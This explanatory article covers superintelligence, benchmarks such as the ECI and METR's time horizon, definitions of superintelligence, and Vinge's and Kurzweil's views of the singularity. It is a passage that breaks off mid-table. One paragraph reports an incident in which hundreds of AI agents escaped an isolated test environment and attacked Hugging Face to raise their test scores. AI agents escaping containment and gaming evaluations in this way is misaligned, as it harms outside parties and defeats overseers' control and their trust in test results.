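# Superintelligence, the technological singularity and the claim that an AI would run the world's infrastructure

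## What does a newcomer need to know first?

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical kind of artificial intelligence that would greatly outperform the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Some writers, most famously the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, have predicted that its arrival would cause a break in human affairs, called the technological singularity. Nobody had built such a system by late 2026.

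The subject combines three claims. The first is that machines could come to far exceed human intellect. The second is that they could go from roughly human ability to that level quickly, in months or a few years. The third is that such a machine would run the world's infrastructure, meaning power grids, payments, transport and communications. Each claim can be true while the others are false, though people who write about the singularity often treat them as a set. Machines could overtake people slowly, over decades. A burst of rapid improvement could end before it got far past human ability. Simple automatic controllers already run pumps and power stations with almost no intellect, and a brilliant machine might never be given authority over any infrastructure. The economist Noah Smith separates the claims on his blog, Noahpinion. He expects AI to become superhuman in most fields within a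 fairly small number of years at its present steady pace, with no need for an "intelligence explosion", a very rapid rise in ability driven by AI's own work on AI.

### How developers build and use a model

Most of the systems in question are large language models, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude. Such a model is a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable values, called weights. Developers set the weights through training rather than by hand. They start with random weights, run enormous amounts of text through the function, have it predict the next fragment at each point, and repeatedly adjust the weights slightly to improve the predictions. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, a program or a person scores them, and the developers' software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

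Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as with a maths problem or code that has to pass a test. It is much harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) draws this contrast from reporting by MIT Technology Review. The difference probably explains much of why current models are so much better at some things than at others.

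Training compute is the amount of calculation used to build a model, usually counted in arithmetic operations. Other things equal, more compute produces a better model. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* puts the United States' compute at around ten times China's, and the resulting lead in model ability at about seven months.

Other things are rarely equal, though, because researchers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of compute. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability. If one team needs 8 units of compute to reach some level and a second team, with a better method, needs 2, the second team's efficiency is four times as high. Compute and efficiency multiply, so a developer with three times the compute and four times the efficiency can train a model that would have taken twelve times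 the compute under the old method. The distinction matters for any argument about how fast AI will improve, because compute comes from chip factories and power stations, while efficiency comes largely from ideas, which an AI might itself supply.

Training is a large cost that the developer pays once per model. The finished weights are a file that the company can load onto as many machines as it can afford, running thousands of copies at once. The copies also work quickly and don't need time off. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Noahpinion, estimates that today's models work at about ten times human speed, and that an automated researcher would therefore do roughly 50 times as much in a calendar week as a human one. (A week has 168 hours and a working week about 40, so the multiplication gives 42.) METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, is more cautious. It reports in *Task-Completion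 Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete successfully. That qualification matters because speed is of little use on a task that the model gets wrong.

Anthropic has given an example of many AI agents working quickly together. One of its engineers asked Claude Fable 5.2, a model released in November 2026, for a prototype operating system. Over eight days, the model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents that wrote, tested and reviewed code. The result boots on a laptop and has its own drivers, file storage and login screen, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. This is the company's own account, and a prototype is some way from a system people would rely on.

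On its own, a language model only produces text or other output. To turn it into an agent, developers wrap it in a scaffold, a program that passes the model's output to tools such as a web browser or a command line, feeds the results back in, and repeats. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists typical uses: filling out online forms, updating customer records, researching on the web, and installing and testing software. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

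The tools and permissions that people give an AI agent mostly, but not entirely, determine what it can affect. In a widely reported 2026 incident, described in the newsletter Telling the Future, hundreds of agents escaped a supposedly isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an online repository of AI software, to try to get better test scores.

### AGI and doubling times

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as a person. Definitions vary substantially, since "most tasks" might mean 60% of them or 99%, and "a person" might be an average adult or a leading professional. Current models are especially hard to classify because their abilities are so uneven. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thezvi reports that the business-school professor Ethan Mollick called Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI". Jagged here means far above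 human level on some tasks and below it on others that look no harder. AGI is a lower bar than superintelligence, and much of the argument about the singularity is about how long it would take to get from one to the other.

Claims about speed usually come as a doubling time, which is how long a quantity takes to double. A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period. If it starts at S and doubles every d months, its value after t months is S × 2^(t/d).

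Suppose that an AI can complete tasks that take a person one hour, and that this length doubles every four months. It would reach eight hours after one year, 64 after two, and 512 after three, or about thirteen working weeks. If it doubled every seven months instead, it would reach only about 35 hours after three years, which is why people argue so hard over seemingly small differences in the rate.

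Growth in this example is rapid, but the doubling time never changes, so the percentage gain per month stays constant. The stronger versions of the intelligence-explosion argument require a doubling time that keeps shrinking.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Researchers usually measure models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a rule for scoring the answers. According to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, a benchmark is useful for one to three years. After that, the good models all score near the top, and the benchmark can no longer distinguish between them or track further progress.

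Epoch AI, a research institute, built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to get round this. It is a single score for a model's general ability, and by mid-2026 Epoch AI was combining 41 benchmarks to produce it. For each benchmark Epoch fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve, which in its simplest form is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and a the steepness with which scores rise. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should get half marks. Epoch does not set the difficulties by hand. Many models have taken several of the same tests, and from those overlaps a statistical fit can estimate all the capabilities and difficulties together. Overlaps also make it possible to compare an old model with a new one that never sat the same test.

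The scores are useful only for comparison. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, gets 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 gets 150, with no maximum. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166, Claude Fable 5.1 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol 162. GPT-6 Astra is thus 16 points above GPT-5, not much less than the 20 points between GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Comparing scores over time also shows how the pace of progress changes. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reinforcement learning and to "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

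The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is more reliable for ranking models than for measuring how much better one is than another, and how far to trust the gaps between scores is disputed. Epoch treats the scale as linear, so a rise from 140 to 150 should in theory be as impressive as one from 100 to 110. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the ECI to IQ, where the spacing of points depends on the statistical model's assumptions and need not match equal steps in real ability. Epoch partly concedes this, warning that other things people care about may not rise in step with the index. When the ECI launched, for instance, a gain of 5 points went with roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, so linear growth in the index corresponded to exponential growth in the time horizon.

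A single number also doesn't show how a model's abilities vary between fields. In Lee's breakdown, GPT-6 Astra scores 170 for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scores 167 despite its lower overall score. Specialised systems can score low while being excellent at their one job. Developers can also inflate a model's score by tuning it to well-known benchmarks.

The ECI measures performance on benchmarks, which is only a stand-in for useful work. Epoch gave six models, including the two at the top of the index, real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

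### METR's time horizon

METR instead measures AI ability by how long tasks take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the time skilled people need for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve for the agent's chance of success against the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

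A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, though an agent may finish them in a fraction of that time. The 50% success rate is an average across such tasks, and an agent's chances vary from one task to another. For example, METR puts GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A long task must also be a single connected piece of work, so a thousand one-hour maths problems in a row still count as one-hour tasks.

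In the 2025 paper, METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. By May 2026 the best models were too capable for the test, and METR warned that it could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. On 20 November 2026 METR published an extended version with much longer tasks, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to press accounts, including *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information, the best models' horizon is now about a working week and doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows about tenfold in a year.

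This measure has many limits, most of which METR acknowledges. Its tasks came mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity until *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other areas, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. METR found similar exponential trends there, but at very different absolute levels. The tasks also have full instructions and a result that a program can check, whereas most jobs involve other people and unwritten goals. The AI is compared with people new to the project, who are slower than colleagues who know it. A 50% success rate is also far too low for running a power grid. METR publishes an 80% horizon too, but not a 99% one, because that would require many more tasks, all of them very short.

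The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that these gaps make the chart a misleading guide to the future. He says data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real work, and that the distance between forecast and reality is widening. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives him some support. The company estimated that by October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. This suggests that the tasks they complete half the time are a few hours long at most, compared with about forty hours on METR's tasks. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI's tasks come from its researchers' own work and include the mess that METR's suite leaves out. But a gap of roughly ten times should worry anyone who reads the METR line as a forecast of what AI will do in an office, let alone in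 a control room. OpenAI's agents are still improving, since they completed only 23% of these tasks in March.

### Where AI stood in late 2026

By the end of 2026 the best models were superhuman in some mathematics and coding and uneven elsewhere. According to Patel, a model could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, and in programming contests models went from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, among the most famous open questions in mathematics. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, reported a comparable claim in *AI #196*, that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days of November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026),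 but abilities remained uneven. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came top of a broad test of commercially valuable work, but they judged it bad at software engineering. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #197* that it was more intelligent than its predecessors but in many ways less useful, and he still thought AI models remarkably bad at writing. On a simulated two-armed robot, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% and GPT-6 Astra 29.8%. When METR had models design new tests of AI, which takes judgment about what is worth measuring, its staff found none of the designs useful.

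## What counts as superintelligence?

All definitions of superintelligence describe something much better at thinking than people are, but they differ on which people it must surpass, at what kinds of thinking, and by how much. Depending on the definition, the AI systems of late 2026 look either fairly close to superintelligence or nowhere near it.

### Definitions in words

The oldest definition still in common use comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since "any man" includes the champion of every field, the machine has to beat the best chess player at chess and the best lawyer at law. But it only has to beat them one at a time, so it could meet Good's definition and still be outperformed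 by a company with 50,000 staff. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion starts from the fact that designing machines is also an intellectual activity. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century, according to organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the word "superintelligence" standard with his 2014 book of that name. He defines it as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. "Virtually" forgives a few weak spots, and "any intellect" leaves room for things other than computers, such as enhanced human brains. Bostrom then distinguishes three forms, which Katja Grace's reading-group guide to the chapter, *Superintelligence 5*, summarises:

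- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. At a thousand times human speed, it would get through a year of thinking in about nine hours.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. It does best on tasks that people can split into parts and work on in parallel.
- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans can't do in practice, in roughly the way that humans can do things other animals can't.

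Grace illustrates the difference with the task of finding a fact on the internet. Someone working at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten ordinary people searching at once find it only a bit sooner. Bostrom expects the forms to converge eventually, since any one of them could build the others.

A machine could qualify as the speed form of superintelligence without ever having a thought that an ordinary person couldn't have. Today's models work fast and can run as thousands of copies, so they already have some features of both the speed and collective forms.

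In 2023 Google DeepMind researchers proposed a scale called "Levels of AGI", which rates a system's performance separately from its generality. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) describes its six levels, from Level 0 (no AI) to Level 5 (superhuman), where a system outperforms 100% of humans. Level 4 requires performance at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults. The chess computer Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo are listed as narrow systems at Level 4, while the entry for general systems is marked "not yet achieved". The DeepMind researchers define superintelligence as a general system at Level 5. Their definition omits the word "far" from Good's, so a machine only slightly better than the best human at everything would qualify.

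*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a later paper mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, sets the bar much higher. It requires superintelligence to outperform large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. It suggests imagining tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, roughly as many as in a whole research field or a large corporation, working on a single problem for ten years. That is at least 100,000 person-years of work. The machine has to reliably do better and finish perhaps ten times sooner, within about a year.

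The experts in this comparison have only the technology of 2010, because otherwise they could first build a superintelligence and then have it solve the problem. No machine would then ever count as better than people. Genewein and colleagues also considered calling a system superintelligent once adding a large group of humans to it made practically no difference. They decided against this, partly because it might be a much harder standard to meet than the one they chose. Even a system that met their definition would not be all-powerful, since it would have to wait for experiments to run and for people or machines to build things.

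The most widely signed definition of superintelligence, and one of the loosest, comes from the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. The demand doesn't define the word, but an introductory paragraph above it refers to AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), uses "most" instead of "essentially all" and omits "significantly". The two wordings are interchangeable as slogans, but a law that used "most" could apply years earlier, because a system might outperform people on most tasks long before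 it did so on nearly all.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

All of the definitions above compare machines with people. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted an absolute scale. An IQ score only places someone within a group, and they expected some machines to outperform others by many orders of magnitude. They began with an informal idea, that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The agent can be anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions. The environment is whatever sends back the observations and rewards. An agent called π then has the score

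Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E. The parts are as follows.

- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in environment μ. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so V lies between 0 and 1.
- E is the set of all such environments that a computer program could describe. They can involve chance, so betting on coin tosses is in.
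- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A trillion zeros in a row have low complexity, because a short loop can print them. A trillion random digits have high complexity, because there is generally no shorter way to produce them than to list them.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight on each environment. Every extra bit of complexity halves it, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts for about a million times as much as one with a 30-bit description.

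The weights build in Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Legg and Hutter point out that IQ tests do the same. Nearly everyone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10, although a more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next. An intelligent agent tries simple patterns first, so they want a test that rewards this on average.

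*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence (2025)* supports measuring intelligence by the quality of decisions across many environments but rejects using Occam's razor to weight those environments. The objection matters because different weights could change how the same agents rank.

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, also acknowledge that the formula is hard to turn into a usable test, because no program can calculate K exactly for every environment. The formula ranks agents on a continuum without marking where superintelligence begins. Genewein and colleagues, who include both Legg and Hutter, use it only as a theoretical backdrop. At the top of the continuum they place AIXI, an idealised agent that by definition gets the highest possible score and that no computer could run.

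### A system that proves theorems but can't run an office

Suppose a system can prove theorems that have defeated mathematicians for a century but can't write a decent letter, plan a trip or keep a shop's accounts. The best models of late 2026 are a less extreme version of this. Besides the Navier–Stokes result, Genewein and colleagues list hundreds of mathematical manuscripts released in a single batch, many of them in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Yet the best models still fell short when Epoch AI gave them its own office work.

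| Definition | Compared with | Range of tasks | Is the theorem-prover superintelligent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | The cleverest individual | All intellectual activities | No |
| Bostrom | Humans | Virtually all domains of interest | No |
| Levels of AGI | 100% of humans | Narrow and general systems rated separately | Level 5 as a narrow system, far lower as a general one |
| Genewein and colleagues | Tens of thousands of experts over ten years | Virtually all | No |
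| Statement, introductory text | All humans | Essentially all cognitive tasks | No |
| Statement, press release | All humans | Most cognitive tasks | Probably not, but it depends on how one counts tasks |
| Legg and Hutter | Nobody | All computable environments, simple ones weighted most | No threshold, and the score could be low or fairly high |

Most of these verdicts are easy, since every definition in words requires some breadth. The verdict under Bostrom's definition is a little less clear than it looks, because the theorem-prover does intellectual work that humans couldn't do in practice, which is how he describes the quality form of superintelligence. Only his general definition, which requires superiority in "virtually all domains", excludes it.

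Genewein and colleagues' comparison with experts is demanding even in mathematics. If an AI proved a famous old conjecture, that would be some evidence that it had outdone the whole field, because mathematicians had been trying for generations. But tens of thousands of people have never worked together on one mathematical problem for a decade, so nobody knows what such a group would achieve.

The press release's "most" is hard to apply because there is no natural way to count tasks. Someone could easily reach a majority by counting every branch of mathematics as a separate task and all office work as one.

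Legg and Hutter's formula gives the oddest result. They consider Deep Blue, which plays superb chess and nothing else. It scores very low because chess is only one environment, and its complexity gives it a small weight. The theorem-prover would score equally badly if it could only do mathematics. But if its talent for finding patterns carried over to simple unfamiliar games, it could score well despite being useless at work. Those games carry nearly all the weight, while an office full of people counts for almost nothing because it presumably takes a very long program to describe. A critic might fairly conclude that the formula shouldn't be used to decide whether a machine can replace anybody.

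### Why there is no agreed scale

Most of these definitions include a word like "far", "greatly" or "significantly", and such words need a scale. Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* why nobody has a satisfactory scale.

People who agree that intelligence is real and important still disagree about what it is. AI researchers avoid the question by testing many separate capabilities, but someone then has to decide how much each should count. Ord cites the AI researcher François Chollet, who defines intelligence as the ability to learn efficiently, or capability per unit of input such as training data or compute. On that view, a model that needed much of the internet to learn to program may be less intelligent than a teenager who learned from two books, even if the model writes better code. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI (2026)*, a follow-up to "Levels of AGI", proposes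 a taxonomy of human mental abilities that a general system should match. This would make the testing more systematic, but someone would still have to choose the weights to produce a single ranking.

Even if everyone agreed on a ranking of all AI systems from least to most intelligent, Ord points out, the ranking wouldn't show how far apart they are. His example is chess. Researchers rate chess programs with Elo scores, and these scores have risen roughly in a straight line. But an Elo score is the logarithm of a player's strength, which is defined so that the odds of one player beating another equal the ratio of their strengths. By the usual convention, a gain of 400 Elo points multiplies the odds of winning by ten.

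If a program gains 50 Elo points every year, its Elo score rises linearly. But its strength grows exponentially, multiplying by about 1.33 each year, or tenfold in eight years and a hundredfold in sixteen. Both descriptions fit the same game results. Ord is unsure whether there is a fact of the matter about which scale is more natural. The Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon are a similar pair of scales.

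"Ten times as intelligent as a human" has no definite meaning until someone chooses a scale, and neither does a claim that AI progress is exponential. Genewein and colleagues partly avoid this problem by stating their margin in experts and years, which are natural units. This is probably the best feature of their definition, even though nobody could run the comparison.

An AI can also reach the top of a scale without being superintelligent. Engineers often measure reliability by the average time between failures. If a system stops failing, that average becomes infinite, even though its success rate has only reached 100%. Ord thinks METR's time horizon is somewhat like this. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of tasks in the test, at any length. The system might still be poor at learning on the job, need far more examples than a person does, or lack creativity.

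### Who uses the word, and what for

Companies have mostly used "superintelligence" to name a goal, and increasingly as a brand. Meta set up Meta Superintelligence Labs in mid-2025, and that July Mark Zuckerberg promised "personal superintelligence" for everyone, an assistant that would help people to reach their goals and even to be better friends. Such an assistant would not need to outperform the cleverest human at anything. In November Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, announced that it would pursue "humanist superintelligence", which he said would stay within limits, serve people and tend to specialise in particular fields. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) discusses that phrase under the same heading as "shifting goalposts", understandably, because a system that was superhuman only at medicine would not meet Genewein and colleagues' definition, for the same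 reason as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins.

Government now uses the word as a general label for advanced AI. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the Associated Press described as an agreement for the firms to police themselves. The accord is voluntary, and its main provisions are internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A company could adopt these for the models it already sells, none of which comes close to Good's machine.

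Campaigners use "superintelligence" for something they want to prevent or postpone. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, has proposed delaying it until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group thinks people can't stop the technology but can slow it down until the world is ready. The Future of Life Institute's Statement had 71,390 signatures in a late count, including 5,000 from a parallel petition. The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the political strategist Steve Bannon, Prince Harry, and researchers at several leading AI companies.

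Campaigners can be careless with the term too. When the Statement came out, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". The accompanying poll found that 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development, and 64% thought superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it was safe and controllable. The 95% appears to be everyone outside the 5%, which would include people who were unsure.

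Critics of the industry think the word "superintelligence" mainly helps the people selling AI. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue in *The AI Con* (2025) that even "artificial intelligence" is a marketing term, and "superintelligence" is easier to criticize because it names a product that nobody has. The AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* (2025) makes a more political argument about AGI, that objections to a company's energy use, treatment of workers or market power start to look petty if people believe it is about to build a machine that will solve everything. The vagueness of "superintelligence" helps companies because they can offer customers a friendly assistant while letting investors imagine the machine Good described.

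One of the Statement's signatories gave the usual reply in Asia Times, writing that superintelligence "isn't just hype" but a strategic goal backed by hundreds of billions of dollars and some of the world's best researchers. This is right about intentions but is weaker evidence that the goal is achievable, since investors have funded impossible things before. A better reply is that Good wrote his definition in 1965, long before there was an industry to promote, and that many people who now use the word want governments to ban superintelligence. Critics can answer that warnings about a product's terrifying power also advertise it. That seems plausible for an executive with shares in the company, but much less so for a retired admiral or the Pope's adviser on AI, both of whom signed.

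The charge of marketing therefore fits some uses of the term better than others. If a company claimed to have built what Genewein and colleagues describe, outsiders could disprove it by finding tasks on which groups of experts still did better. It is much harder to say what would count as failing to deliver a personal superintelligence.

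## What did Vinge, Kurzweil and others mean by the singularity?

Stanislaw Ulam (1958) wrote *John von Neumann*, an account of the mathematician's life and work, after his friend died in 1957. In it, he recalls a conversation with von Neumann about how technology and ways of life kept changing faster. He wrote that this seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. Later writers on the singularity often trace the idea to this sentence.

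Ulam's sentence about the singularity is limited evidence. He was paraphrasing an undated conversation with von Neumann, and he left it unclear which of them chose the word "singularity". In a letter to Robert Oppenheimer of 30 December 1957, Ulam (1957) said he had written his first draft "in haste" to meet a deadline. The sentence follows a remark by von Neumann that people might lose interest in science, and it doesn't mention thinking machines.

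In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally. The function 1/x has one at x = 0, because its value grows without limit as x shrinks toward zero, and it has no value at zero. A worse kind is called an "essential singularity". In any region around it, however small, the function takes almost every possible value. Both men would have known the technical meaning, though they may have meant "essential" only in its everyday sense.

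### Vinge's wall across the future

Vinge first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982 and wrote about the idea in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry quotes his prediction that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". This was partly a practical problem for a novelist, because nobody could write a realistic story about interstellar travel if superhuman minds were coming soon. Vinge thought that a story set more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

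The black hole was probably only a loose comparison. Telling the Future explains that a singularity in physics is a place where the equations no longer make sense. Ord adds that physicists often take a singularity in a model as a sign that the model fails there and that something it left out must determine what happens. Vinge meant something close to this. He defined the singularity as a point where "our old models must be discarded", and he did not claim that anything would become infinite.

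Vinge thought von Neumann had meant ordinary technical progress going so far that nobody could foresee the results. For Vinge, the singularity required a mind smarter than any human's to cause it. Without such a mind, he thought, progress would only give people more technical riches than they could absorb.

He made the full argument in a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, lists four routes to greater-than-human intelligence:

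- Developers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks and their users "wake up" together as a superhuman entity.
- The links between people and computers become so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect directly.

Having several routes to superhuman intelligence made Vinge more confident that one of them would work. He thought amplifying human intelligence was very likely much easier than building pure AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a human. So far this looks wrong, since the systems that now beat people at mathematics and programming are AI models, while brain implants are still mainly experimental aids for people with serious disabilities.

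Vinge had two reasons for thinking that prediction fails beyond the singularity. The first is speed. Animals adapt only as fast as natural selection allows, whereas people can solve many problems thousands of times faster by first imagining the results of an action. Machines that ran such simulations much faster still would leave people about as far behind as people have left other animals. The second is the quality of thought. Vinge called a human-like mind running at high speed "weakly superhuman" and doubted that it was a good guide to what was coming. A dog's mind running very fast for a thousand dog-years would probably never reach a human insight, and a "strongly superhuman" mind might be as far beyond human minds as human minds are beyond dogs'.

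Vinge was inconsistent about how much can be known about life after the singularity. He told *Wired* in 1995 that the future beyond it was "completely unknowable", according to a record kept by Elon University. Yet in the 1993 paper he discussed human extinction, immortality, and a world in which human-like minds survive as components of larger ones. If the future were completely unknowable, there would be no reason to think any of these more likely than anything else. The weaker claim, that forecasts become much less reliable once the most capable planners aren't human, is easier to defend. The stronger claim can also do harm. According to an essay from the Long Now Foundation, people who believe in an approaching horizon stop planning for the decades beyond it and come to treat haste as a virtue.

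Vinge thought no ban could work, because every advance in automation gives whoever has it an economic, military or even artistic advantage. A government that forbids such advances only ensures that someone else gets them first. He also argued that competition would make safety rules built into the machine fail, since any rules strict enough to work would make it less capable than its unrestricted rivals.

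The events of 2026 partly test Vinge's argument. In September Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI publicly agreed. Anthropic and OpenAI still took part in November's rush of flagship releases. The companies might have moved even faster without Amodei's appeal, but what they did is roughly what Vinge would have expected. His argument is weaker against an international ban with inspections. Training a leading model takes enormous data centres and chips that very few factories can make, so a secret project would be harder to hide than most people would have guessed in 1993.

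Vinge also took seriously the possibility that the singularity would not happen. If brains turned out to be far more powerful than most researchers thought, he expected computer hardware to start levelling off in the early 2000s, because nobody would manage to automate its design. In comments from 2003, printed in a later edition of *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), he says he had missed the strongest objection, which concerned software. Engineers might have all the hardware they needed but never learn to organise it into a superhuman mind. *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* also lists his 2007 talk "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?"

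Hardware kept improving, although the clock speeds of individual processors levelled off. Developers also got round much of the software problem by training models instead of writing them line by line. In 2003, Vinge had suggested watching for something like this when he named the use of biological ideas in massively parallel systems as one of the two most important trends.

### Kurzweil's curves

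The inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil predicted the singularity by extrapolating trends in technology. In "The Law of Accelerating Returns" (2001), he argues that technology accelerates because people use each generation of tools to build the next. In his account, any one method follows an S-curve, improving slowly, then quickly, then levelling off as it nears its limits. By then engineers have strong reasons to look for a replacement, so the overall trend continues.

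Kurzweil's main example is the amount of calculation that $1,000 buys, which grew during the twentieth century through five kinds of machine: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He also thought the doubling time was itself shrinking, which makes growth faster than exponential. He concluded that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000.

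Kurzweil (2001), in *The Singularity*, describes the singularity as a merger of human and machine intelligence, so people take part in it. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005, partly available from The Kurzweil Library), he expects that before the middle of the century growth rates will be so steep that they look vertical and seem to "rupture the fabric of human history". But he adds that they will look this way to people who have not enhanced themselves, so in his version Vinge's wall depends partly on the observer.

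Kurzweil predicts that machines will match human intelligence by 2029 and that the singularity will come in 2045, when the machine intelligence created that year will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. In *So what is the singularity?* (2005), he says he expects machines to go beyond the human level because information technology will keep accelerating and because machines can share what they know instantly, which people can't. According to LessWrong, the trends behind the 2045 date include computer hardware, internet speed, gene sequencing and the resolution of brain scans. Kurzweil kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), where he expects tiny robots to connect people's brains to computers in the 2030s and human intelligence to grow a millionfold or more by 2045.

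Kurzweil did not expect a singularity in the mathematical sense. In a 2003 exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, which Ord cites, he preferred an equation under which growth keeps getting faster but never reaches infinity at any particular date. His reason was that he couldn't see how infinite knowledge or infinite information processing could come "from a finite world". (He has allowed for one exception, which is highly speculative, in which a future civilisation creates and colonises new universes.)

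Kurzweil was wrong to claim in 2005 that technology was reaching the "knee of the curve", the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable and soon afterwards explosive. An exponential curve has no such stage. If something doubles every year, a graph of the last thirty years looks flat until the final few and then rises steeply. A thirty-year graph that ends ten years earlier has the same shape if you rescale the vertical axis, so the knee appears just before the right-hand edge wherever the graph ends.

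### Three schools that disagree

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted these ideas into three schools in a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Each school makes a modest core claim and a much bolder one.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technological change feeds on itself, so people who expect as much change as in the past will underestimate it | Change follows smooth curves, so one can date new technologies fairly precisely |
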